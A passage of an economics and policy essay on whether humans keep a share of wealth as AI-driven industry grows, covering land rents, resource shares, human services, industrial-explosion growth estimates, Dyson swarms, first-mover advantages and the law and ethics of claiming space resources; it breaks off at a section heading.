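British landowners are a well-documented example of people who mostly kept a scarce asset while new capital outgrew it. Piketty and Zucman (2013), in *Capital is Back*, estimate that farmland was worth between four and five years of national income around 1700. Total national wealth was about six and a half to seven years of income, so farmland made up between 57% and 77% of it. Writers at the time put land's share at about two-thirds, according to a history on the website of the Hopkin Thomas Project.

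Piketty and Zucman describe farmland's value today as negligible. Britain's total wealth relative to income is again close to its 18th-century level, but it now consists of assets such as housing, offices, machines and patents. Landowners didn't become poorer at first. The history on the Hopkin Thomas site cites an estimate that land was worth £720 million in 1800, more than twice the highest estimate of all national capital a century earlier, though inflation accounted for some of the increase.

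New capital was only one reason for the decline. Farming's share of national income fell from over two-thirds in the 18th century to a few per cent today, because people don't eat proportionally more as they get richer and farmers learned to grow more on each acre. Death duties forced some families to sell land, but selling land transfers ownership without changing the total value of farmland.

Much of what landlords owned in 1700 was also capital that people could produce more of. Landowners may have spent 3% to 4% of national income each year on drainage, irrigation, planting trees and other improvements. Piketty and Zucman think unimproved land may have been worth only about one year of national income, plausibly between half a year and a year and a half. One year of national income was about 15% of national wealth, so the decline in farmland's share of wealth was partly other kinds of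 capital replacing these improvements.

In the late 18th and early 19th centuries, American farmland was worth only one to two years of national income, compared with three to four in Europe. The frontier made land so abundant that the low price per acre outweighed the larger area. Later, steamships and railways brought American grain to Britain, where it competed with British landlords' harvests.

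In the American South, land was plentiful but labour was scarce, and a landed elite made its fortune through the monstrous practice of enslaving people. Piketty and Zucman estimate that the market value of enslaved people equalled up to three years of income in the Southern states, which brought private wealth there close to European levels relative to income. When land is plentiful, the income goes instead to whoever controls the next scarce resource.

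Some British landowners profited greatly from the scarcity of land. The Grosvenor family's fields on the edge of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in the country. Their land became valuable because people wanted to live near other people. By 2010, British housing was worth more than three years of national income, although that figure includes the buildings.

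### Natural resources since 1970

Eden and Kuruc find that natural resources earn less than 5% of world income, about 3% in 2019, with no trend since 1970. They count oil, gas, coal, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. Over the same period the world's population doubled, and labour and physical capital grew much faster than the use of land, fresh water, timber or wild fish. If resources had been essential in the sense above, their share should have risen. Since it stayed flat, Eden and Kuruc set the elasticity at 1.

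This may be partly because scarcity changes what people invent. Eden and Kuruc cite work by Hassler and colleagues showing that fossil fuels can be very hard to replace in the short run and still keep a steady share of income, if inventors respond by finding ways to use less. A sudden burst of growth might give landowners very high incomes for a few years before substitutes arrived, though AI inventors might develop those substitutes sooner.

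Eden and Kuruc show that resources would have to be very hard to replace for their share of income to reach 30%. If resource use halved relative to everything else, the elasticity would have to be about 0.21. They also say they don't want to extend their results far beyond the range of past experience. A growing machine economy would leave that range quickly, and over many doublings even a small error in the elasticity would have a very large effect. The next table applies their formula to a resource that starts with 3% of income and stays fixed while everything else doubles repeatedly.

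| Elasticity (σ) | After 1 doubling | After 10 doublings | After 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 6.3% | 48% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1.1 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

After one doubling, the three rows differ too little to tell apart in a series that jumps whenever the price of oil does. After 44 doublings, the owners of the fixed resource receive either about half of all income or almost none. The flat share since 1970 is good evidence against a strong bottleneck in an economy like today's, but it isn't enough to determine what would happen in one a trillion times larger.

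### What space can replace

Eden and Kuruc assume that people can't increase the supply of natural resources. That is reasonable for Earth, but an economy that can mine asteroids and put solar collectors around the Sun can increase the supply of energy and common materials. This lowers the value of Earth's own sources of them, just as grain from the American prairie lowered the value of English wheat land.

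Trammell and Patel note that pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres. They think such land might eventually become much more valuable if people start covering the world with solar panels and robot factories. An acre that receives an average of 160 watts of sunlight per square metre, covered with panels that convert a fifth of it to electricity, would produce roughly 1.1 million kilowatt-hours a year. If panels cost almost nothing and electricity sold for one cent a kilowatt-hour, the rent could approach $11,000 a year. But if solar collectors in orbit could deliver electricity for a tenth of a cent a kilowatt-hour, no solar farm would pay more than about $1,100 a year for the acre.

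Land itself accounts for little of a suburban house's price, since a quarter of an acre of Montana pasture costs only $230. The rest pays for the building and for nearness to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy. They suggest that quadrillionaires might bid up the world's most beautiful beach but would have no interest in a million family homes around Kansas City. Trammell and Patel may be too pessimistic about nearness to people, which could matter more to those who no longer have to work. Those people would then want to live near friends rather than offices, and friends can move somewhere cheaper together.

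Trammell and Patel expect the natural resource share to stay low for a long time and to rise to 100% only as technology approaches its limits. By then, machines would be so easy to copy that an extra one would be worth nothing without energy to run it and somewhere to put it. Economists who count urban land as a natural resource already get a share much higher than 5%, but Trammell and Patel think urban land's part of it would shrink if capital could move anywhere without losing value.

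Even if all income went to the owners of resources, humans would be rich relative to AIs only if they owned those resources. If machines filled Earth before industry could leave it, human landowners would collect nearly all income for as long as industry was confined to Earth. If industry had already spread through the solar system, landlords would still win in the end, as Ricardo argued, but most of the rent would go to whoever owned the orbits and asteroids. Humans who owned all of Earth and nothing else would get about one part in 2.2 billion of the rent from sunlight.

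Resources from space can't replace everything. A solar collector near Mercury, for example, doesn't add to the supply of Mediterranean beaches, medieval cathedrals or apartments overlooking Central Park. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell lists natural beaches and historical artifacts among the goods that will stay scarce, along with private road lanes and cleared flight paths for jets.

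Land and other scarce things would keep the human share of wealth from shrinking only if their total value grew along with the machine economy, which depends on what AIs want. The *Mona Lisa*, for example, may be worth about $900 million, according to Trammell. Its price can't exceed what a human or museum can pay if only humans care about it, but if AIs wanted it too, a human owner could sell it for a piece of the solar system. An AI might prefer the original to a perfect copy, as human collectors do, but there is little evidence about this yet.

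### Human company as a scarce good

The most widely owned scarce thing is a person's own time. Machines might do every job equally well and people might still want a human nurse, teacher or singer. Trammell shows how even a mild preference of this kind could give workers most of all income. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods each person consumes and L the quantity of human services, and let the enjoyment they bring be

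10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can bring up to 10 units of enjoyment and human services only 1, so this example doesn't assume a strong preference for human services. But extra machine-made goods soon become nearly worthless, while the supply of human services stays fixed. With L at 1, people spend 9% of their income on human services when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

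Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero as machines bring new things to buy, and compares human services to Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today. Its makers could keep it as scarce as they liked, but its share still fell because rivals invented hundreds of other drinks, rather than just making more 7Up, which would have left people longing for a Coke.

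There is some evidence for this from the whole American economy. Trammell cites a 2023 study in which Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make, and that capital goods have been getting cheaper. Both should have raised labour's share of income, but it fell because new technology kept creating more uses for capital. The study covers a period when people still had to build and run the machines, so it may understate what full automation would do.

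Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone may skip even a free concert they would enjoy if a machine can offer a much better evening. Live performance is already a small part of the American economy. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of GDP, and its wages come to less than 0.6%.

Imas thinks performers are the wrong example. In the interview with Patel, he describes a much larger "relational sector" of jobs in which customers will pay more if a person stays involved. A doctor might leave the paperwork and even the diagnosis to a machine but still tell the patient the news. In one of his experiments, people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they valued it much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell sharply, while the price of the AI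 print didn't change. Imas suggests people were paying for a connection with the artist, which they no longer felt when hundreds of others owned the same picture.

The experiment supports the idea that people value human origin for its own sake. It can't show how much of their income they would spend on it if they were a hundred times richer. The fall in price at 500 copies also suggests the premium may be hard to preserve in any service with many customers.

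Even if Imas is right, human services can't support the human share of wealth by themselves, because the customers are human too. Suppose humans receive 100 a year in dividends from machine-run firms, and spend half of all their income on one another's services and half on machine-made goods. They pay each other 100 in wages, so their total income is 200. If AIs receive 9,900, the wages raise the human share of income from 1% to 2%. But if AI income grows a thousandfold while the dividends stay the same, the human share falls to 0.002% with the wages and 0.001% without them.

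Wages that people pay one another move money among humans without bringing any in from outside. Patel points out that people also want machine-made goods, so part of their money keeps flowing out to the machine economy, where there is no demand for human baristas. Imas agrees that there is no particular reason to expect an independent AI to prefer dealing with people. Without dividends, rents or transfers from the machine economy, humans would have to run down their savings or live on what they could make for one another.

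Human services could do much more to spread wealth among humans. If a few people owned all the human-held shares, their spending on tutors, nurses and musicians would give everyone else an income. But an owner who put everything into more robots would buy none of these services, and his fortune would outgrow that of an owner who bought them.

### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful measure is the share of world income that goes to land and natural resources, with urban land counted separately from the buildings on it. If that share rises steadily while machine-run industry doubles several times, Earth's resources are a bottleneck and human landowners hold a valuable asset. If it falls, land is losing relative importance, as British farmland did. The price of open land with good sunlight and a power connection should respond earlier than the price of houses. A rise in house prices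 alone would be weak evidence, since people might be spending their new wealth on nicer places to live.

Imas wants surveys that ask people what they would pay for the same service if a person did all of it, one part of it or none of it. He says economists have almost no such data. The surveys would need to follow the same people as they got richer and as machine versions improved, because Trammell and Imas disagree mainly about how fast new machine-made goods will win customers away from human ones.

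Nobody can survey future AIs, but if some of them get their own budgets, their spending will be easy to record. If they regularly buy beaches, paintings or human conversation, they will bring outside money into the human economy. If they buy only chips, power and launch capacity, human owners of scarce things will be able to sell them only to other humans.

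## How fast the frontier could be developed, and by how many

Human landowners can collect large rents only while industry stays on Earth, so how much they collect depends on how soon it leaves. The pace of growth also affects who gets the resources of space. A claimant who starts a year late loses little if the economy doubles every 25 years, but could lose nearly everything if it doubles every month.

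### Once machines can build machines

In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson estimates that once AI could do all human work, physical capital would at first double about once a year. The doubling time should then fall, because a larger economy builds more AIs and robots, which find better ways to build the next ones. Davidson thinks a doubling could take weeks near the limits of technology.

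Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gets almost the same starting figure from US government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds, and replaces every worker in them with a robot or computing hardware. Binder then looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if all their output went into expanding them.

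If an economy had only one industry, and machines worth 100 made new machines worth 100 each year while 10 worth wore out, the stock would grow by 90% a year and double in 13 months. Real industries need one another's products, and those that need the most equipment slow growth, but with American production methods of 2017 the doubling time is still roughly a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and extra factories would have no workers. Robots would remove the labor shortage cheaply. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

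The next table shows how the figure changes with the assumptions. It also draws on the longer series behind Binder's essay, especially *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* and *Part 3*.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| Half of output consumed | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | just over 2 years |
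| Existing and older methods, chosen to suit robots | 4 to 8 months |

The last row is the least certain. It assumes firms stop building offices and buy cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a 30-year machine is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some firms would also go back to old methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne, which makes it the better design if robots supply the labour.

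The first doubling of energy production would take longer than later ones because today's economy makes too few machine tools relative to other goods. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the first doubling after full automation takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. Running every factory day and night would cut the first to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would raise it back to about four.

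Shortages of most minerals wouldn't slow development much, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil would run short after the economy had grown a few times over. Some readers of the series expect advanced chips to delay development, since chip plants are complicated and take years to build. Binder thinks chips are too small a part of the equipment to matter much, but admits not having studied them in detail.

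### Why most economists expect far less

The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) describes a survey of 69 leading economists that ended in February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year. Employees of AI companies gave the same median forecast, according to the paper's abstract.

The researchers also asked the economists to suppose that by 2030 robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people, and that AI could run a company as well as a competent chief executive. Even then, the median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the economy every 20 years. The economists were quite unsure, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%, but even at 7% the economy would take ten years to double.

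Some economists pointed out that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Others noted that electricity and cars took decades to raise productivity, and that no developed country has kept up double-digit growth. Binder has a good answer to the historical argument, which is that no earlier technology could manufacture its own workers. Binder's model also includes construction times, but it measures physical output, while the economists were forecasting GDP, which counts goods at their prices. If machine-made goods became very cheap, output could double several times while GDP rose much less. That can explain part of the gap between one year and 20, though probably not most of it.

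Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a more developed reason to expect slow growth. If a product takes 20 tasks in fixed proportions and machines take over 19 of them at almost no cost, all the workers move to the last task, output rises 20-fold, and then it stops rising. Jones and Tonetti's economy is less rigid, but every task in it is essential, so a limit on any one task keeps total output finite even if the output of the others is unlimited. They call the tasks that limit total output "weak links".

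They fit this model to 70 years of American data and run it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. In a companion piece, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

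Binder uses the same one-in-20 example to draw the opposite lesson, that a 20-fold expansion would leave plenty of time, and plenty of AI researchers, to automate the last task. Since 20-fold growth is only a little more than four doublings, the two sides disagree mainly about how long the last few tasks would remain unautomated. Binder starts from full automation, so the calculation doesn't estimate when or whether that will happen. A note introducing a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, fairly complains that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. If full automation does happen, though, a doubling time of one or two years seems better supported than one of 20 years.

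### When a lead widens by itself

Under steady growth, a lead never gets proportionally larger. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the one that starts 50% bigger stays 50% bigger. Davidson considers what would happen if growth itself sped up as an economy got larger, and uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time in years, and k sets the overall pace of growth. Under this formula, a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01, two countries with starting outputs of 3 and 2 begin by growing at 3% and 2% a year.

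| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |

Growth also speeds up in the smaller country, but too late to help. Under the formula, the larger country's output becomes infinite four months after the last row, which is impossible. The formula only roughly describes the period before physical limits slow growth.

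Davidson's first objection to the model is trade. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so what matters is which trading bloc is bigger. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to pull ahead alone. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's industrial revolution raised its share of world output eightfold, and the United States and its allies are already above half.

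Another obstacle is that no country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips involves many countries, and without Dutch lithography machines, America would have to rediscover how to build them. If breaking off trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader whose output doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so Davidson doesn't think this would stop a determined country. The leader might also separate gradually, or threaten to break off trade to get better terms.

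Davidson finds the objection that technology spreads much more convincing. Copying is easier than inventing, which is why Japan and China caught up so quickly in the last century. No one country has most of the world's factories, machines and workers, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would build the new robots in Germany. The leading country could prevent this only by stopping its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson considers that possible after a coup, or if a bloc of allies set out to leave authoritarian countries behind, as American limits on chip exports already do to a small extent.

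A last objection is that cutting people off sets a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 cut off the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to cut anyone off, although a single country's government could stop its own citizens from splitting off.

The objection from trade also applies to AIs and humans. If AI-owned firms made up a tenth of the economy and traded freely with everyone else, the model would treat both as one bloc that grows together. In the model, AI-owned firms could pull ahead only if they kept their technology to themselves and already produced most of what they needed. While AIs still depend on human-owned factories and power stations, human owners have the stronger position in the model.

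### The heat limit

Growth at this pace would soon make Earth too hot. Earth can get rid of industry's heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so industrial heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would raise its surface temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7 degrees Celsius. The table applies this to energy from sources such as fusion and leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would increase the warming.

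| Doublings of human energy use | Added heat, compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.016% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 8 | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | 16% | 11°C |

Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. They would still add some, because they are darker than the deserts where people tend to put them. The amount of sunlight reaching the ground also limits how much energy they can collect. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Shulman describes waste heat as the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around.

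Eight doublings of energy use would make the climate intolerable. That would take eight years if energy use doubled every year, and more than 220 years at the economists' 2.5% a year. Much of the machine economy does not need to be on Earth, and machines in orbit can radiate their heat into space. But a firm that pays nothing for the heat it releases has little reason to move. Heat would push industry into space only if governments limited how much could be released, or if it began to impair the machines themselves.

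### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) contains the best-known plan for collecting energy in space on a large scale. They calculated that launching probes to every galaxy within reach would need about six hours of the Sun's output, and proposed dismantling Mercury to capture that energy. Machines would mine the planet and turn the rock into solar collectors in orbit, which would send back power for more mining. The plan allows five years to turn rock into working collectors. The whole job would take about 31 years, with most of the material mined in the last four.

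It may seem odd that so much growth fits into three decades when each collector takes five years to make. The reason is that a collector can pay for hundreds of others in that time. As a rough check, suppose that:

1. A square metre of collector near Mercury turns a third of the sunlight into about 3,000 watts of power.
2. A tenth of that power goes into lifting rock off the planet, which is enough for about a tonne a year.
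3. Half the rock is usable and a square metre of collector weighs four kilograms, so the tonne makes about 130 square metres of new collector.
4. In five years that comes to about 650 square metres.

Six rounds of 650-fold growth, taking 30 years in total, would turn one square kilometre of collectors into a complete Dyson swarm. The swarm would double in a little over six months on average, so nearly all the mining would come at the end.

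Other estimates are much slower. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) suggests that building a Dyson sphere would probably take far more than 1,000 years. It cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's figure that rearranging a planet the size of Jupiter would use 800 years of the Sun's total output. Mercury would be far easier to take apart, because overcoming its gravity takes only about 78 minutes of that output. The paper also points to cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took centuries, but the finished parts of those structures couldn't help build the rest. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes a small swarm launched from Mars. Work might begin in the late 2030s, and by 2090 the swarm might supply about as much power as the world used in 2019.

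Heat is a serious difficulty for the Mercury plan too, which *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* sets out to criticise. If machines on the surface lifted most of the planet in four years and wasted nine-tenths of their power, the waste would heat the surface to about 13,000 degrees, more than twice as hot as the Sun's. Machines that wasted only a tenth and could work at 700 degrees Celsius would need around 1,500 years to do the same job, unless there were another way to get rid of the heat.

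A swarm doesn't need a whole planet, though. Collectors weighing 100 grams a square metre would take only a fortieth as much rock, which the same machines could lift in about 60 years. With foil weighing 10 grams a square metre, it would take about six years. Asteroids would be easier to mine, because their gravity is weak and they have more surface per tonne to shed heat. Three decades is therefore a reasonable guess for a thin swarm, if someone has already built factories that can copy themselves in space.

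How fast such factories could copy themselves is very uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a deliberately cautious 1980 design for a 500-ton probe that would have needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. Because some living things copy themselves in days, the 80,000 Hours summary suggests that a few months could be a conservative estimate for the machine economy.

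### What a head start is worth

Davidson left open whether a claimant with 60% of the economy could take much more than 60% of the solar system. Part of the answer is simple arithmetic. Suppose two claimants start with equal outlays and grow at the same rate until they have used up everything within reach, but one starts earlier. The table shows how much the earlier one gets.

| Head start | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every month |
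|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 51% | 52% | 67% |
| 1 year | 59% | 67% | 74% | 99.98% |
| 4 years | 80% | 94% | 98% | nearly 100% |

With a doubling every seven or eight months, slightly slower than in the rough check above, a rival who starts four years late would need about 80 times the leader's initial outlay to catch up. If the leader spent $500 million, the rival would have to spend $40 billion and launch all the equipment at once. The leader's advantage would also become overwhelming long before the swarm was complete. A swarm that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would still be ten doublings, or six to seven years, from completion, but it would already supply 20 billion times as much energy as humanity uses today.

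One objection is that no capable rival would wait four years. Anyone who could build self-copying factories in space could presumably build them on Earth too, and would already be expanding as fast as possible. When the economy doubles every year, pausing for a year gives up as much proportional growth as the United States would achieve in 25 years at its current rate. If every serious claimant understands this, they will start within months of one another, and a one-month gap makes little difference in the first three columns of the table.

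This reply is persuasive when rivals have the same technology and can see what the others are doing, but weaker if one of them can hide. Thin collectors turned edge-on would be almost invisible from Earth, and a firm could describe the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, though probably not for long. A weaker power might put all its resources into space while stronger ones concentrated on their economies at home. Collectors closer to the Sun can also shade those farther out, so a latecomer with better materials might take sunlight from the leader, or the leader might shut out everyone else.

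The number of rivals also matters. Suppose the leader is a year ahead of ten equal followers and everyone doubles every year. The leader gets twice as much as each follower but only a sixth of the total. The spread of technology, which makes it hard for one country to outgrow the rest, would therefore also tend to divide the frontier among them.

But eleven claimants would leave humans with nothing new if AIs owned them all. Having more claimants helps humans mainly by making it more likely that humans will own at least some of them and that savers can buy into them.

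### The cost of racing

Having more claimants also increases waste. Suppose a prize goes to a single winner, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal rivals then do best to spend a quarter of the prize's value each, or half in total. Ten equal rivals spend 9% each, or 90% in total.

Waste on this scale would raise the human share of wealth without making anyone better off. If new wealth were 1,000 times existing wealth, a fixed human holding would be about 0.1% of the total. If the race used up nine-tenths of the new wealth, the same holding would be about 1%. Humans who owned shares in the racing firms would be much poorer than if the firms had agreed to divide the new wealth.

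Some of this spending would have lasting value, because a claimant in a hurry builds more collectors sooner and they keep working afterwards. The losses come from duplicated launches, equipment designed for speed rather than durability, and weapons to guard a claim.

Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to the stars in the 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. The colonists at the front of an expanding wave are always descended from those who moved on fastest. After enough jumps from star to star, the front consists of colonists who use what they find to reach the next star, even if most people would have preferred otherwise. A single solar system has room for too few jumps for selection to work in quite this way, but competition among firms could have a similar effect if investors back whichever firm expands fastest.

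### How far away this is

Nobody has yet built a factory in space that can copy itself. NASA drew up a design for one on the Moon in 1980 but never built it. The Japanese mission Hayabusa2 and the American mission OSIRIS-REx together brought back about 127 grams of asteroid material. Private firms such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised only tens of millions of dollars to mine asteroids.

Companies have much more ambitious plans for orbital computing. Google's Project Suncatcher is working on solar-powered AI satellites, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centres. A million satellites with 100 kilowatts of solar panels each would produce 100 gigawatts, about 0.5% of present human energy use. Reaching the Sun's output from there would take about 52 doublings.

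Factories on Earth would make all of these satellites, so their number would grow only as fast as people built and launched them. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes direct growth, in which an ordinary industry makes more robots, from replicative growth, in which robots make robots. For robots to match the human population by 2050, their number would have to rise by 73.5% a year from 2025, doubling every 15 months. Even growth at that rate would be weak evidence about Binder's forecast if people were still building the robots.

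The test is how long a group of automated factories takes to double its own equipment with hardly any human work. Electricity is a good second measure because it is slow to expand and hard to fake. If a large country's power supply doubles within about five years of robots becoming able to do nearly all factory work, Binder is right and most of the surveyed economists are wrong. If it grows by a few per cent a year for the following decade instead, the weak links do limit growth.

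For space, the first number to watch is the launch cost per kilogram. If solar equipment weighs ten kilograms per kilowatt and lasts ten years, launching it at $1,000 a kilogram adds 11 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, which is more than many factories now pay for electricity. At $100 a kilogram, it adds about one cent. Launch prices could physically fall well below that, since putting a kilogram into low orbit takes only about nine kilowatt-hours of energy.

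Launch costs will matter less once machines in space can use local materials. Each tonne launched supports ten tonnes of equipment if a tenth of each new machine, by mass, still has to come from Earth, and 100 tonnes if only a hundredth does. A company that got the share down to a hundredth could expand far beyond what its rivals could afford to launch, and would depend little on suppliers on Earth.

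## Who may claim what nobody owns

A company that could build its machines from asteroid rock would still need other people to accept that it owned the rock. The argument that the human share of wealth will vanish assumes that people would accept this, and that whoever reaches a resource first may keep it. But governments haven't yet written rules for most of what is in space, and on one view the human share will depend mainly on the rules they choose.

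If wealth grows many times over, the human share ends up close to the fraction of new wealth that goes to humans. A treaty that gave each of 8 billion people an equal part of the Sun's output would start that fraction at 100%. Each person would get 4.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Under a first-come, first-served rule, the fraction could be anything, including nearly zero.

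### Taking without harming anyone

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the philosopher John Locke argued that people come to own an unowned thing by working on it, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A man who takes a long drink from a river harms nobody, because the next person has a whole river left. Locke added that nobody should take more than they can use before it spoils.

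Suppose a claimant puts collectors around the Sun, lets Earth keep its sunlight, and takes 90% of the rest. No human loses any property. The remaining 10% is still about two trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so it certainly meets Locke's requirement to leave "enough" for others. It is less clear that what remains is "as good", because a second claimant with the same ambitions would find 90% of the sunlight already taken. Locke's rule against letting things spoil favours the claimant, since sunlight that nobody collects is lost. Locke also counted the turf his servant cut as his own, and by that reasoning whatever an owned AI mined would belong to its owner.

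Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), noticed that a strict reading of Locke could forbid ownership altogether. If ten people take plots of land until none is left for an eleventh, the tenth person has wronged the eleventh, so the tenth plot wasn't free to take. But then the ninth person left no plot that the tenth could rightfully take, and so wronged the tenth, and so on back to the first. Nozick therefore required only that others be no worse off than if the thing had stayed open for everyone to use, and he didn't count losing the chance to claim it as a loss.

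The claimant around the Sun passes this test even if it takes all the sunlight that misses Earth, because nobody was using that sunlight and people may now be able to buy power that wasn't on sale before. But Nozick held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The owner of the swarm would be in that position if people on Earth came to need power from space to eat.

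In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares the claim with only one alternative, in which nobody ever owns the resource. Suppose an AI takes the sunlight, and the trade that follows raises human income from 100 to 101. If humans had owned the sunlight jointly and hired the AI, they might have had 10,000, but Nozick's test doesn't count the missing 9,899. The objection is especially strong here because a shrinking human share consists entirely of gains that humans might have had and didn't get.

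On the common-heritage view, unowned resources already belong to everybody, so anyone who uses them owes everyone else something. Thomas Paine applied this to farmland in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). He wanted landowners to keep the value of their improvements but pay for the ground itself, with the money used to give everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. A claimant with solar collectors around the Sun would likewise own the collectors but pay rent for the light.

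It is hard to settle how much rent a firm should owe. In the earlier example of a firm that spends 100 to fetch an asteroid worth 1,000, the surplus is 900. If the firm had to hand over all of it, it would have no reason to go looking. The theory also has to define who the heirs are. If AIs with minds counted equally with people and outnumbered them a thousand to one, an equal division would leave humans with about 0.1%.

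### What the law settles

Well over 100 states, including every major space power, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I makes the use of space free to all states and calls it "the province of all mankind". Article II bans national appropriation "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation ...". Article VI makes each state responsible for its private firms' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise those activities.

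Lawyers have argued for decades over the word "national" in Article II. Salter (2026) suggests in *How do we settle the final frontier?* that private settlements may fit existing law more easily than public ones. But a private title is worth little unless a state enforces it, and a state that kept everyone else off an asteroid for one of its companies would be doing much of what Article II forbids.

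The phrase "province of mankind" is also in dispute. On 3 November 2026 President Trump proclaimed that space is "the province of all humans" and open to development and permanent settlement by American citizens. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*, points out that the proclamation provides neither direction nor money. Smith also quotes Scott Pace, a senior space official in Trump's first term, who thinks the phrase fits the treaty but doesn't make space a commons in the legal sense. In *Star Wars*, Common Wealth does treat space as a legal commons, one of the few that international law still protects, and wants the political left to defend it against companies that would bring private ownership there.

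The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have settled the matter in favour of common heritage. It covers the whole solar system apart from Earth, and it bars any state, organisation or person from owning natural resources "in place", meaning before anyone has dug them up. Its members must set up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible, partly to share the benefits equitably. O'Brien argues in *Beyond UNISPACE* that such a regime is now needed. But fewer than 20 states have joined the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China aren't among them.

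By contrast, a 2015 American law lets citizens own, use and sell resources they recover in space. The right begins only when they have obtained the material, so a firm that has spent years surveying an asteroid doesn't own the ore inside it. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

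The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, support the American reading. More than 60 states have now accepted that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a working site where other operators should coordinate before entering. A zone ends when the work does, so a mine that never closes could keep its zone indefinitely.

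A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is negotiating its own principles, which would not bind anyone either. *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles WG SRA*, by the group's chair and vice-chair (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), uses three colours to distinguish the original text, edits made in meetings, and proposals that the group had not yet discussed in detail. A clause much like the one in the Artemis Accords was still in dispute in October 2025. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) reproduces it with square brackets around the parts that states could not agree on, including whether it should cover the use of resources as well as their extraction.

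Freeland published a much cleaner draft in September 2026. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, thinks the principles may become the foundation of international law on space resources. The group has planned up to six meetings before spring 2027 and hopes to reach consensus that year, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026).

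### Whole asteroids, sunlight and AI owners

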